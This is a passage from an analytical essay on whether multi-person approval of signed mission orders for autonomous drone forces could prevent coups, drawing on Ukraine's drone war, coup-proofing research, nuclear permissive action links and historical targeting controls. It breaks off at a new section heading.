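The reason is that each order now permits 60 times as much. The narrow order covers 20 drones for two hours, or 40 drone-hours, and the wide one covers 2,400. For a force of a given size, multiplying the drone-hours in each order divides the approvers' work by the same factor, so reducing their work this way always means giving commanders more latitude. The area will probably grow too, since drones that stay out all day need more room than drones sent to one bridge. The more work approvers have, the more tempted they will be to sign wide orders, and a commander planning a coup can request one just as other commanders do.

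Quicker reading would reduce the load without widening the orders. The key holders' devices could highlight only the fields that differ from the previous order, which might cut the reading time from ten minutes to two and the load to 2.5 person-hours every hour. But someone who has signed 30 nearly identical orders in a shift may well sign the next one out of habit, without thinking about the field that changed.

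Mission checkpoints would also take little labour. According to *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, the war in Ukraine uses an estimated 200,000 remote-controlled drones a month. Human pilots fly these, so they would not need a mission checkpoint, but the number gives the scale of a large drone war. If the same number of autonomous drones flew in groups of 20, with half an hour of approvers' time per group, the approvals would take 5,000 person-hours a month, or about 31 full-time jobs. Any army fighting on that scale can spare 31 people, but it will have more trouble finding 31 who understand the orders and don't owe their careers to the officers requesting approval.

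The army could instead set up ten panels of five, each responsible for 100 of the 1,000 drones. Under narrow orders, each member would read for six hours a day. But a panel would receive a new order every 24 minutes, day and night, and each member would have to sign three orders in five, so each would be on call for more than 14 hours a day. Adding panels also makes it more likely that at least one contains a corrupt quorum. If each key holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt, that probability is about 8% with ten panels, compared with 0.86% with one. The damage is limited if the corrupt panel can release only its own 100 drones. If any panel could sign for any drone, a disloyal general would need only one corrupt panel to release all 1,000.

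### When the link is down

Ukraine offers the best current evidence on how often drones lose contact. According to *The Autonomous Battlefield*, Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones expecting that within minutes the enemy will jam the control link or spoof it with false signals that the drone accepts as real. Both armies increasingly use drones that then switch to onboard software and continue until the link returns or the mission ends. The operators' success therefore depends on how well they programmed the drone beforehand.

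An order signed before launch fits these conditions well, but a checkpoint in mid-flight does not. The article concludes that the side that waits for human approval will lose, but this refers to forces that need a person to approve actions during the fight. It recommends that commanders set the area, time limits, permitted targets, prohibited actions and conditions for aborting before launch, which is close to what key holders would sign. The article does not measure how much waiting slows a force, and there are still only thousands of drones that can find and strike targets without continuous control, compared with millions of piloted ones. The war in Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that links fail, but much weaker evidence about how autonomous forces fare without them.

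Checkpoints hinder missions that need to change. Suppose 30% of missions run into something the order did not allow for, such as the destroyed bridge at Harn, and the link is down in 60% of those cases. Then 18% of missions stall. With 50 orders in force, nine would stall, affecting 180 of the 1,000 drones. Those drones can circle, land, go home or carry on with a task that no longer makes sense. Circling drains their batteries and gives the enemy time to shoot them down.

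An army could bring the average number of drones at work back to 1,000 by buying about 22% more, but spare drones elsewhere on the front would not make up for the loss. The idle drones would all be in places where the plan had failed, which is where the commander needs them most.

An enemy who understood the system could also cause the stall on purpose by blowing up the bridge and jamming the river before crossing outside the drones' area. He might not know the limits of the order, but he would soon learn them by watching the drones always turn back at the railway.

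Rules that require a person's consent near civilians create similar gaps. *The Autonomous Battlefield* suggests that a commander might let drones strike armoured vehicles in a defined corridor but require human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. That rule covers about 0.8 square kilometres around each building. In a town of 20 square kilometres with ten such buildings, spaced so that the circles don't overlap, drones without a link could not strike in nearly 40% of the town, and the enemy would move its tanks there. This is attack approval, and much of the disadvantage is worth accepting, because otherwise jammed drones would decide for themselves whether to fire beside a school. Jamming does not affect fibre-optic cables, so a drone that trails one could still receive confirmation, but only as far as the cable reaches.

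### How drone missions are planned in Ukraine

In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in what was reportedly the first offensive carried out entirely with unmanned systems. *The Autonomous Battlefield* describes ground vehicles laying and clearing mines and firing on the defences, while drones kept watch, dropped bombs and crashed into targets. The machines did not communicate with one another, so the pilots, who sat in separate places, watched shared video and timed their actions by hand. The attack destroyed the Russian positions, and Ukrainian infantry later took the ground. According to the article, the brigade lost no machines to jamming because of careful planning and disciplined communications.

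A checkpoint before launch would probably have harmed this attack very little, since the brigade had prepared it thoroughly. But if something had gone wrong, the pilots could have talked to each other and tried something else, which an autonomous force outside its orders could not have done. This is also only one successful attack, and a brigade has good reason to publicize its successes. The article does not describe who had to approve the mission or how long approval took, so it is unclear how much time three more signatures would have added.

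Frequent software updates would create another problem for mission checkpoints. Ukrainian units update their drones' software about every two weeks, according to the article, and a technique that works on Monday may fail by Friday. Key holders rely on that software to decide what counts as a tank, and they would face about 26 versions a year. They could have each one tested, which would slow the updates that keep the drones useful, or sign without knowing how the new version behaves.

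### Attacks on the approvers

A three-of-five rule lets an enemy ground the whole force by removing three key holders. This would be far easier than shooting down 1,000 drones, and states do hunt senior people in wartime. *The Autonomous Battlefield* describes Israel and the United States as successfully targeting Iran's top leaders in early 2026. An enemy could also stop key holders from signing without killing them, by cutting their communications or making them move too often.

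The earlier calculation assumed that each key holder was absent 10% of the time. Suppose that attacks raise this to 30%, still independently, while each key holder's chance of corruption stays at 10%. The table compares three rules for a force of 1,000 drones under the narrow orders.

| Rule | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Chance that absence blocks an order | Reading time per hour, in person-hours |
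|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 16% | 12.5 |
| 3 of 10 | 7.0% | 0.16% | 12.5 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.16% | 4.7% | 20.8 |

Going from five key holders to ten while still requiring three approvals almost eliminates the risk that too few holders are available, but it makes a corrupt quorum eight times as likely. Requiring five of ten reduces both risks compared with three of five, but it takes two-thirds more reading, and five people have to be awake for every order. An army can therefore protect itself against both missiles and plotters by using more of its approvers' time, which pushes it back towards wide orders.

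As with corruption, these figures would not hold if the key holders shared a weakness. If they all sit in one bunker or use one communications network, a single strike could remove them all, and a larger panel would not help.

### Armies that guarded against coups

Rulers have long weakened their armies to protect themselves from their own officers. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. A ruler may split the army into rival forces, move commanders often, purge officers he distrusts and promote others for their loyalty. Mission checkpoints have the same purpose, so coup-proofed armies provide the closest historical evidence of how much checkpoints might reduce fighting power.

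The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge gives the most detailed account in a dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge, 2011), and a later book, *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge, 2015). She compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, pairs she considers evenly matched on most other factors that might explain how well they fought. She asks whether units held together under fire, could use basic tactics and could carry out complex operations, and relates the answers to four practices that political leaders control: how they promote officers, how much they let units train, how far they centralize command, and how freely they let units share information.

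The most telling comparisons are between units of the same army. Saddam Hussein, who had helped to seize power through a coup, chose officers for loyalty and kept decisions in his own hands. Iraq could not break the stalemate for most of the first six years of its war with Iran. In 1986 he loosened these controls for the Republican Guard, a force that had begun as a palace guard, but kept them for other units. The Guard improved quickly, and its victories in 1988 ended the war against a country with three times Iraq's population. South Vietnam's leaders also treated their 1st Division better than the rest of the army, and it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) adds that the Iraqi army became ineffective again after the war, as Saddam's view of the threats he faced changed, and fought badly in 1991 and 2003.

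Culture and wealth can't easily explain such changes, because they don't vary between divisions or change in two years. But the four practices usually changed together, so the cases can't show how much of the damage came from centralized command alone. Saddam also gave the Guard better officers and more equipment, which would have helped under any system of command. Talmadge studied only the armies of non-democracies, and she presents the article on Iraq as developing a theory, not testing one.

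Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing, or guarding against coups, harms leadership, initiative and coordination between units. They tested this statistically by comparing attackers and defenders in battles. According to Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, they found that attackers lost more soldiers for each enemy soldier killed when they had done more coup-proofing than the defender.

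This covers many more battles than Talmadge's cases, but it measures something less like a checkpoint. Sudduth treats it as evidence about counterbalancing, which means dividing the armed forces into rivals that can check each other, and a state can do that without centralizing decisions. Loss ratios are also a rough measure. Talmadge points out that an army may have few casualties because it is very good, as the Americans were in 1991, or because it collapses at once, as the South Koreans did in 1950.

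Sudduth also finds mixed evidence that coup-proofing prevents coups. In one study she reviews, larger paramilitary forces were associated with fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, but the number of rival forces made no difference. A state could therefore weaken its military and get little protection from coups. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders who have weakened their armies in this way try to compensate with alliances or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

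### Would machines suffer in the same way?

Of Talmadge's four practices, centralized command applies most directly to drones. In her account, an army whose leaders keep tactical decisions to themselves can't improvise in a fast-moving battle, but it can still carry out operations that are "pre-planned (and pre-approved)". She puts the Egyptian army of 1973 in this class. It followed a carefully rehearsed plan to cross the Suez Canal and did much worse when the fighting moved beyond that plan. Drones under signed orders would have the same strengths and weaknesses, for a similar reason.

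The other three practices apply less to drones. Promotion for loyalty is irrelevant to the machines themselves, although a president may choose key holders that way. A checkpoint doesn't limit software training, because developers can train the software in simulation and copy it to every machine, though live exercises would also need signed orders. It also doesn't stop drones from sharing what they see. Coup-proofed armies suffered from all four practices at once, so their record probably overstates how much a checkpoint alone would reduce the performance of autonomous forces.

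Machines also recover from tight control faster than soldiers do. Soldiers who have spent years waiting for permission have to learn to act without it, and the Republican Guard needed about two years of new officers and training. A drone can use its full range of abilities as soon as someone signs a wider order. The officers who command the drones may not adapt so quickly. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) warn in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that networks that let a distant commander see everything may turn him from a coach into a chess player, and that this close monitoring can damage trust. Officers who ask three strangers for permission several times a day might lose the habit of deciding for themselves.

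A badly designed checkpoint could make machines resemble a coup-proofed army much more closely. Talmadge found that the worst-run armies both centralized command and split it among several chains, so that nobody could combine their units. Dividing authorization among ten panels, each responsible for 100 drones, would have a similar effect. An attack with 300 drones would need approval from three panels, and if each has a 16% chance of being unable to sign, there is a 41% chance that at least one contingent stays on the ground. An army with several panels would need a way for one panel to approve a joint attack, and that panel could then release far more than 100 drones.

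### What central approval gives back

Central approval can prevent some attacks on friendly forces. Fifty orders in force make 1,225 pairs that might conflict, too many for a staff officer to compare by eye. A program can compare the orders' areas and times before anyone signs, and warn the key holders if two forces might meet. If the drones at Harn requested permission to use the ford across the railway, the program would show the key holders the neighbouring battalion's position. A drone commander acting on his own initiative might not know the battalion was there.

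This works only if the orders are accurate and the other forces are in the system. Infantry who have strayed from their planned position would not appear in it, and neither would an ally who uses different software. A jammed force would also rely on information that was correct at launch but may since have become outdated. The benefit is largest for planned attacks and smallest in confused fighting, where soldiers most often lose track of each other.

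The same program could help with coordination, for instance by timing drones to arrive just after the artillery stops. The best armies Talmadge describes combined initiative at the bottom with coordination at the top, and she treats both as necessary for complex operations. A checkpoint might improve coordination while limiting initiative. It would then help an army in a deliberate river crossing but hurt it in a pursuit.

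Delay can also be useful when the two sides' machines are reacting to each other. *The Autonomous Battlefield*, though it emphasizes speed, warns that autonomous attacks could set off autonomous defences, and that within minutes both sides might be in a larger fight than any commander intended. Requiring three new signatures before drones can cross a border would give people time to stop this. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that fast, remote technology will tempt political leaders to start preventive wars and bypass their advisory staff. A rule that several people must approve a mission forces a leader to consult at least those people, though this is a check on him only if he didn't choose them for their agreement.

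Finally, clear limits might make commanders more willing to use autonomous machines. A general who can't predict where 1,000 drones will go may refuse to launch them near her own troops, or use them only for reconnaissance. If the drones can't leave a mapped area or fly after 10:00, she can plan around them even if she doesn't trust the software's judgment. It is better for a checkpoint to leave 180 drones idle on a bad day than for doubt to keep all 1,000 in storage. According to *The Autonomous Battlefield*, the U.S. military had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations in March 2026, so we can only guess how many commanders would hold their machines back without such limits.

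## Have militaries accepted central locks and approvals before?

Armed forces have accepted central locks and approvals before, though they often resisted for years and won exceptions. The closest precedent for a signed mission order is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In conventional wars, air forces have flown under a single daily schedule, and presidents have approved bombing targets themselves.

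### Always and never

American leaders wanted nuclear weapons always to work when the president ordered their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers call this the always-never dilemma, because many measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. For example, a code that keeps a rogue officer from using a weapon also stops a loyal officer who hasn't received it. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than other weapons. An army choosing a threshold for its key holders faces the same always-never dilemma.

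At first the United States leaned towards "always". In 1957 President Eisenhower authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was no time for the president to decide, and he wrote part of the instructions himself. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, and in 1976 the government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of it.

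Coded locks would have made this arrangement unworkable. Feaver and Geers note that a commander who has lost contact with Washington must already have everything he needs to give a valid order, so he can make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below him. They think the case for authorizing commanders in advance is much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear air-defence missiles, which have little time to work. A commander of drones that shoot down incoming missiles could make the same argument against a checkpoint.

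### Kennedy's locks

By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its European allies, though American law required it to keep custody of them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, quotes an account in which American inspectors found a German or Turkish pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, with one 18-year-old American sentry on the tarmac to stop him. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without authority, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection team, told him to shoot the bomb.

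In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, both American and allied. The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims. A lock might stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, or keep a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. They could not fully protect against seizure until engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tampered with it.

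Kennedy chose the widest of five options. Wiesner estimated that it would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. If the textbook's count of 7,000 weapons is right, that was about $3,300 per weapon.

Writers disagree about whom the locks were meant to stop. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that they were meant to keep control of weapons that allies held or an enemy might capture, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. The textbook chapter argues that the government presented the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, when a mad American officer was really at the top of Wiesner's list. The memo doesn't quite support either view. Wiesner put the deranged individual first, but he ordered his list by technical difficulty, not importance. He also named "our own" forces among those who might use a weapon without authority, and Kennedy's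 order covered them.

### What the services objected to, and what they gained

The U.S. military resisted the locks for years. Officers feared that they would lose their independence and that a faulty lock or a lost code would leave them with useless weapons in a war. Wiesner answered that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. As a concession, he said any level of command could hold the codes. In an emergency, a headquarters could release them to the American custodian in the field, making the weapon as ready as it had been without a lock.

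That concession weakened the lock in the conditions where an officer was most likely to act alone. It resembles a panel of key holders signing a broad order on the eve of a battle. Still, someone at a higher level had to decide to release the numbers, and a sentry with a carbine could not guarantee that.

In Bellovin's account, the locks also attracted the Pentagon because they let commanders spread nuclear weapons out and move them forward without losing control of them. Bellovin explains that West Germany could not stop a massed armoured invasion at its border with conventional forces, so NATO planned to rely on small nuclear weapons, including artillery shells and mines that soldiers could carry. These had to be near the front, where the enemy might overrun them within hours and a desperate junior officer might fire one.

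Even so, adoption was slow. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the highest national priority. Yet in 1974, during a conflict between two NATO allies, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no permissive action links. According to the textbook chapter, about half of the American warheads in Europe still used four-digit locks some twenty years after development began. Later locks used six-digit and then twelve-digit codes, and could permanently disable a weapon after too many wrong attempts.

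Some weapons went without locks for a long time. Wiesner had no lock to offer for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon. Kennedy's order covered only weapons in NATO commands, not the long-range missiles in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for those missiles until engineers had reported on feasibility. The Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles until about 1997. It argued that nobody was likely to capture a submarine, that messages could not always reach one, and that a launch already needed the cooperation of much of the crew.

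### Eight zeros

Bruce Blair, who had been a launch officer for the Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missiles, claimed in 2004 that for years the code that unlocked them was 00000000. He said Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one.

The House Armed Services Committee asked whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that such a code had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile.

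Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition told crews to keep the eight code wheels on the launch panel at 00000000 under normal conditions, and its launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. A crew member only had to turn a switch. The 1978 edition told the crew to enter an unlock code first, which now came from outside in the launch order. Blair also quoted an official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which describes removing the code from the launch centres so that crews could no longer launch independently.

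This evidence is strong. The denial is true if it means only that no crew ever used the zeros to launch a missile in war, but it's hard to reconcile with the manuals if it means that the panels weren't set to zeros. Since every crew knew the code, it may be more accurate to say that there was no lock than that the code was zero. The manuals alone don't prove Blair's further accusation that the command lied to a series of presidents and defence secretaries.

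The story is weaker evidence that the services sabotaged Kennedy's locks. Blair believed that the zeros violated the spirit of the 1962 order, but that order did not cover Minuteman. Bellovin adds that a permissive action link sits inside the weapon, behind its tamper protection, while the Minuteman code controlled only the launcher. The zeros did not surprise him, given how much the Pentagon feared that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent a launch.

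The Air Force's reason for adopting real codes in 1977 is especially relevant to drones. It wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers and putting each on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers on a shift sleep. That broke the two-person rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other near nuclear weapons or their controls. The Air Force needed a technical safeguard to replace the second person, and it used the code.

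### When several people must agree

Nuclear forces have also relied on the idea behind the threshold rule, that several people must agree. Blair says that Minuteman crews were breaking the two-person rule by sleeping on duty long before 1977, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this.

In 2007 airmen mistakenly loaded six live nuclear warheads onto a plane in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana, where the plane stood unguarded for nine hours. The textbook chapter lists five checks that should have caught the error. One crew used an out-of-date schedule, another did not wait for the inspection to finish, nobody looked at the warheads through the glass portholes, the control centre did not check the numbers the driver called in, and the navigator did not inspect the wing carrying the live missiles. If each check independently failed one time in ten, all five would fail together once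 in 100,000 times. But people who expect others to check tend to check less carefully, so the failures were not independent. Key holders who know that four colleagues will also read an order could easily do the same.

Requiring several people to agree has also worked. In October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. He needed the agreement of the other two senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The officers were in the submarine with the weapon, so they didn't need a radio link. A drone has no crew, so jamming can cut it off from anyone who could refuse an attack.

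From the late 1970s, American planners worried that a Soviet strike might kill the president and leave the nuclear weapons locked. The textbook chapter describes the remedy as a backup system, activated in times of tension, that let combinations of officials or commanders jointly unlock weapons. The nuclear forces thus accepted a quorum that made their weapons easier to use after a disaster. A mission checkpoint would instead add a quorum to forces that can now move on one commander's order.

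### Why Britain has no codes

Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, one of which is always on patrol. Gower (2019), a retired admiral who was the Ministry of Defence's senior official for nuclear command, writes in *United Kingdom* that the system has no permissive action links. The reason is the "last resort" policy. If an enemy destroyed the British government, nobody would be left to send a code, so each submarine must carry everything it needs to fire.

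Only Britain's prime minister, or a deputy named in advance to act after the prime minister's death, may order a nuclear launch. Two operators handle the order at every stage on its way to the submarine. Every new prime minister also writes a letter to each submarine commander, who may open it only after a long series of checks has convinced him that Britain has been destroyed. According to Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), one of the last checks is whether BBC Radio 4's morning news programme has been off the air for several days. The post repeats a nuclear planner's list of four instructions that the letter might contain: join the Americans, sail to Australia, retaliate, or "use your own judgement". The last is an extreme form of mission command because it leaves the decision to the commander.

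The British government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, recommended coded locks in 1966, according to papers that the BBC reported in 2007. The Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders. In Parliament, the MP Frank Allaun asked why British warheads lacked electronic locks (Hansard, 1969). The defence minister John Morris replied that he was satisfied with the existing political and physical control. He added that the Americans were in a special position, because they supplied warheads to allies and had a legal duty to keep custody of them.

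Ministers have since said little more. When a peer asked whether the Trident missiles would have coded devices, the government declined to discuss the details, according to Hansard (1995). In UK Defence Journal's *UK government affirms independence of nuclear deterrent* (2025), a minister repeats that only the prime minister can authorize firing. That rule does not physically prevent an unauthorized launch.

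Part of the British case against locks applies to drones. If an enemy can kill or isolate all the key holders, a lock disarms the force when the country needs it most. The argument that commanders can be trusted is much harder to apply. The Navy could select and train a handful of commanders over whole careers, and they could not fire without the cooperation of other officers on board. One general who controls 1,000 drones would not need that cooperation. Britain has never had an unauthorized launch, but neither has the United States, with or without locks, so the British record does not settle whether locks are needed.

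### Scheduling thousands of flights a day

Unlike nuclear locks, the air tasking order has had to work at the pace of a war. This single document assigns every aircraft in a campaign its flights for the day, with targets, times, radio frequencies and meetings with refuelling planes. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition flew more than 100,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) in 43 days, or over 2,000 a day.

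The U.S. Air Force wanted this system. It had argued since the Second World War that a single airman should direct all aircraft in a theatre, and in the Gulf that airman was one of its own generals, Charles Horner. The Navy and the Marine Corps had more to lose. The Navy's carriers could not receive the enormous file electronically, so aircraft delivered copies every day. The Marines relied on their aircraft to support their infantry and kept a share of the flights for that purpose. Major General Royal Moore, who commanded their aircraft, said afterwards that he had gamed the process by listing far more sorties than he meant to fly, so he could use or cancel them as he pleased. A drone commander who asked for an envelope much wider than his mission required would be doing the same thing.

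The planners needed about two days to prepare each order, and a mobile target might have moved by then. They therefore sent some aircraft to patrol "kill boxes", squares about 30 miles wide where pilots could attack the enemy forces they found. This was a form of mission approval, and it shows that a central schedule can accommodate moving targets by being less specific.

American commanders have used the system in every large air campaign since. They accept it because someone has to keep aircraft from colliding in a crowded sky and ration the refuelling planes. Dave Deptula, an Air Force planner of the 1991 campaign who later became a general, still wanted decisions about individual attacks made at lower levels. Asked about micromanagement in 2014, he advised leaders to "delegate engagement authority to the lowest possible level", Feaver and Geers report.

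The air tasking order comes closest to the tempo a large autonomous force would need, but it is not a lock. A controller can redirect a pilot by radio in seconds, and the pilot can depart from the schedule if it makes no sense. The staff who write the order work for the commander who wants the missions flown, so nobody in the process has the job of refusing him.

### Presidents who chose targets

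During the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, President Johnson and a few advisers picked many of the targets at lunch on Tuesdays. They also drew zones around Hanoi and Haiphong in which pilots needed special permission to attack. Johnson feared that a careless raid would bring China or the Soviet Union into the war. Senior officers objected that the limits gave North Vietnam time to repair damage and build up air defences, and in August 1967 they took their complaints to a sympathetic Senate subcommittee. Johnson released more targets, but he continued to make the final decisions.

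Pilots and generals mostly complied, with one notorious exception. By 1971 the rules allowed raids on North Vietnam only in response to hostile action. Airmen under General John Lavelle bombed without that justification and filed false reports of enemy fire. After a sergeant wrote to a senator about it, the Air Force removed Lavelle from command in 1972. White House recordings that emerged decades later suggest that President Nixon had privately approved looser rules, so Lavelle may have been following one instruction while breaking another. A signed order with the condition "only if fired upon" could fail in the same way if someone fed the drones a false report of an attack.

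During NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, in the Kosovo war, member governments could object to targets, and leaders in Washington, London and Paris reviewed the most sensitive ones. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told the Senate that he would have struck the leadership in Belgrade from the first night. He obeyed the limits anyway, because the alliance would not have fought without them. The reviews did not always catch errors. The CIA proposed bombing what it thought was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Reviewers checked whether the agency was a proper target and approved the strike, but the building was the Chinese embassy, and American bombs killed three people there. Key holders who approve coordinates for a drone force would also depend on maps made by other people.

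### Strikes outside war zones

American presidents have rewritten the rules for killing suspected terrorists outside active war zones four times since 2013.

| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Obama | Senior officials from several agencies reviewed proposals to kill a named person, and the president decided if they disagreed. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and there had to be near certainty that no civilian would die. |
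| 2017 | Trump | Officials approved a plan for each country, and commanders chose targets within it. The requirement of an imminent threat went. |
| 2022 | Biden | The president again had to approve the people whom forces could target. |
| 2025 | Trump | Commanders regained wider freedom to decide whom to strike, according to press reports in February. |

The 2013 rules came close to requiring approval for each attack, while the 2017 rules required approval for a mission and left the attacks to commanders. Both versions had exceptions. The White House could exempt a place from the stricter rules by declaring it an area of active hostilities, as it did for parts of Yemen and Somalia in 2017. Troops could also strike to defend themselves or their partners. In July 2021, while the Biden administration was requiring White House approval for most strikes outside war zones, US Africa Command used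 the self-defense exception to hit fighters who were attacking Somali forces.

As far as the public record shows, the armed forces followed each version. The strikes were few compared with a full-scale war, and a delay rarely put American troops in danger. But no version survived a presidency of the other party. A president had created each one with a signature, and a later president could end it the same way. A mission checkpoint that exists only as presidential policy would be equally easy to abolish, and a president planning to misuse the drones would abolish it first.

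### Why forces complied

The cases differ most in how often forces needed permission and in what they got in return.

| Control | How often forces needed it | What helped them accept it | Did it hold? | Likeness to an autonomous force in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on nuclear weapons in Europe | Never in war | Presidential orders, and freedom to move weapons forward | Yes, after about two decades | Close in mechanism, remote in tempo |
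| Minuteman unlock codes | Never in war | Smaller crews, who could sleep on duty | Yes, from 1977 | Close in mechanism, remote in tempo |
| Air tasking order | Thousands of flights a day | Fewer collisions, shared refuelling, more power for the Air Force | Yes, with exceptions | Close in tempo, but nobody independent approves |
| Target approval in Vietnam and Kosovo | Daily or weekly | Insistence by presidents and allies | Mostly, with evasion in Vietnam | Partial, since people flew the missions |
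| Strike rules outside war zones | Occasionally | Presidential orders, few strikes, broad exceptions | Until the presidency changed parties | Partial, and on a small scale |

Most of these controls began because political leaders insisted on them, but that insistence did not make the controls take effect quickly or last. Kennedy's locks had the highest national priority and still took about twenty years. The controls that spread furthest also benefited the services. With them, the Army could place nuclear shells near the front, the Air Force could employ fewer launch officers, and a general could run an air war without his aircraft colliding. When a control offered no such benefit, commanders looked for exceptions, padded their requests or waited for the next president.

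Nuclear locks were much easier to accept because they rarely had to be opened. No American unit has had to unlock a nuclear weapon in battle, so no commander has lost a battle because a code arrived late. A drone force that needed new signatures several times a day would soon have such losses, and officers would bring them to the legislature as the generals did in 1967. The services resisted central control longest, or won the widest exceptions, where speed mattered most. Minuteman crews might have had only minutes to launch before Soviet missiles arrived, and the kill boxes spared pilots a two-day wait for a new order.

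Almost all of these controls also protected political leaders against their subordinates. An American president or a British prime minister can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. The main exceptions were controls shared between governments, such as NATO's target reviews and the two keys, one British and one American, needed to launch the Thor missiles that the Royal Air Force operated from 1958 to 1963. Britain accepted the American key in order to get the missiles. A mission checkpoint meant to stop a coup by a head of government would have to require that leader to get the consent of other people in his own country, and none of the locks and approvals described here did that.

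## Will armed forces accept mission checkpoints on autonomous systems now?

Officers can object that mission checkpoints contradict mission command, but the objection is weaker if mission command was never about machines. Bunker (2020) took that view in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*. According to the Association of the U.S. Army, which published the paper, he argued that military theorists had never imagined armed robots, so the doctrine was "solely focused on humans waging war". He wrote that machines have no morals or emotions and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice, and he called for a full review of how the doctrine should treat them.

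### Can a machine be a subordinate?

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes treating machines as subordinates under mission command. A commander would give a machine her intent, and the machine would work out the method and could delegate parts of the task to other machines. The chapter takes its ratings of how well each principle of mission command fits machines from Bunker's paper, so the two works largely agree about what machines lack, but they draw different conclusions from it.

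| Principle | Does it apply to machines? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot trust her in return. |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | A machine can share a technical picture of a task. Researchers do not agree that it can share an ethical one. |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Intent can limit what a machine does, but confusion in battle makes it harder to apply. |
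| Mission orders | Yes and no | Simple tasks are clear. Broad missions imply actions that nobody has stated. |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | In complex surroundings a machine is more likely to misread the intent and exceed its limits. |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can calculate risks and choose between them. |

Competence, the seventh of the U.S. Army's principles, is also rated yes. The rating for risk acceptance seems too generous, because calculating a risk is different from accepting it. A commander who accepts a risk knows that she will answer for the losses, which a machine does not have to do.

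In the chapter's fictional example, a ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander has told it to send her a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, the alternative adds 7%, and the vehicle's message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and she later approves. The chapter presents the vehicle's decision as mission command working as it would between people.

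Under a signed mission order with a 5% limit, the vehicle would have had to wait beside the tree, which few people would want for an ambulance. But an armed drone with the same freedom could widen its own permission whenever it lost contact, and plotters could arrange for it to lose contact. An army could reasonably want initiative from an ambulance but not from an armed drone.

Other military writers bring robots under mission command without treating them as subordinates. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommends the seven principles of mission command as a guide for the people who use such weapons, and wants the commander to remain the ultimate decision-maker. Michael, a U.S. Air Force major, was writing about how to employ a weapon, and locking a weapon does not insult anyone. In the research programme described in the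 U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams*, engineers wanted robots to fit into the cycle of intent, trust and understanding so that soldiers would not spend most of their attention operating them.

If mission command rests on trust between people, requiring central authorization for drones need not conflict with it, because a drone cannot resent being distrusted and will not lose the habit of initiative. But the doctrine still applies to the officers who use the drones. At Harn, a checkpoint would leave the battalion commander responsible for a mission that other people could stop.

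The strongest objection based on mission command is probably that officers would answer for a mission's results even though a key holder could refuse to authorize it when the drones were ready to fly. Officers already answer for results under rules of engagement that somebody else wrote, but they know those rules before they plan.

### What American policy already requires

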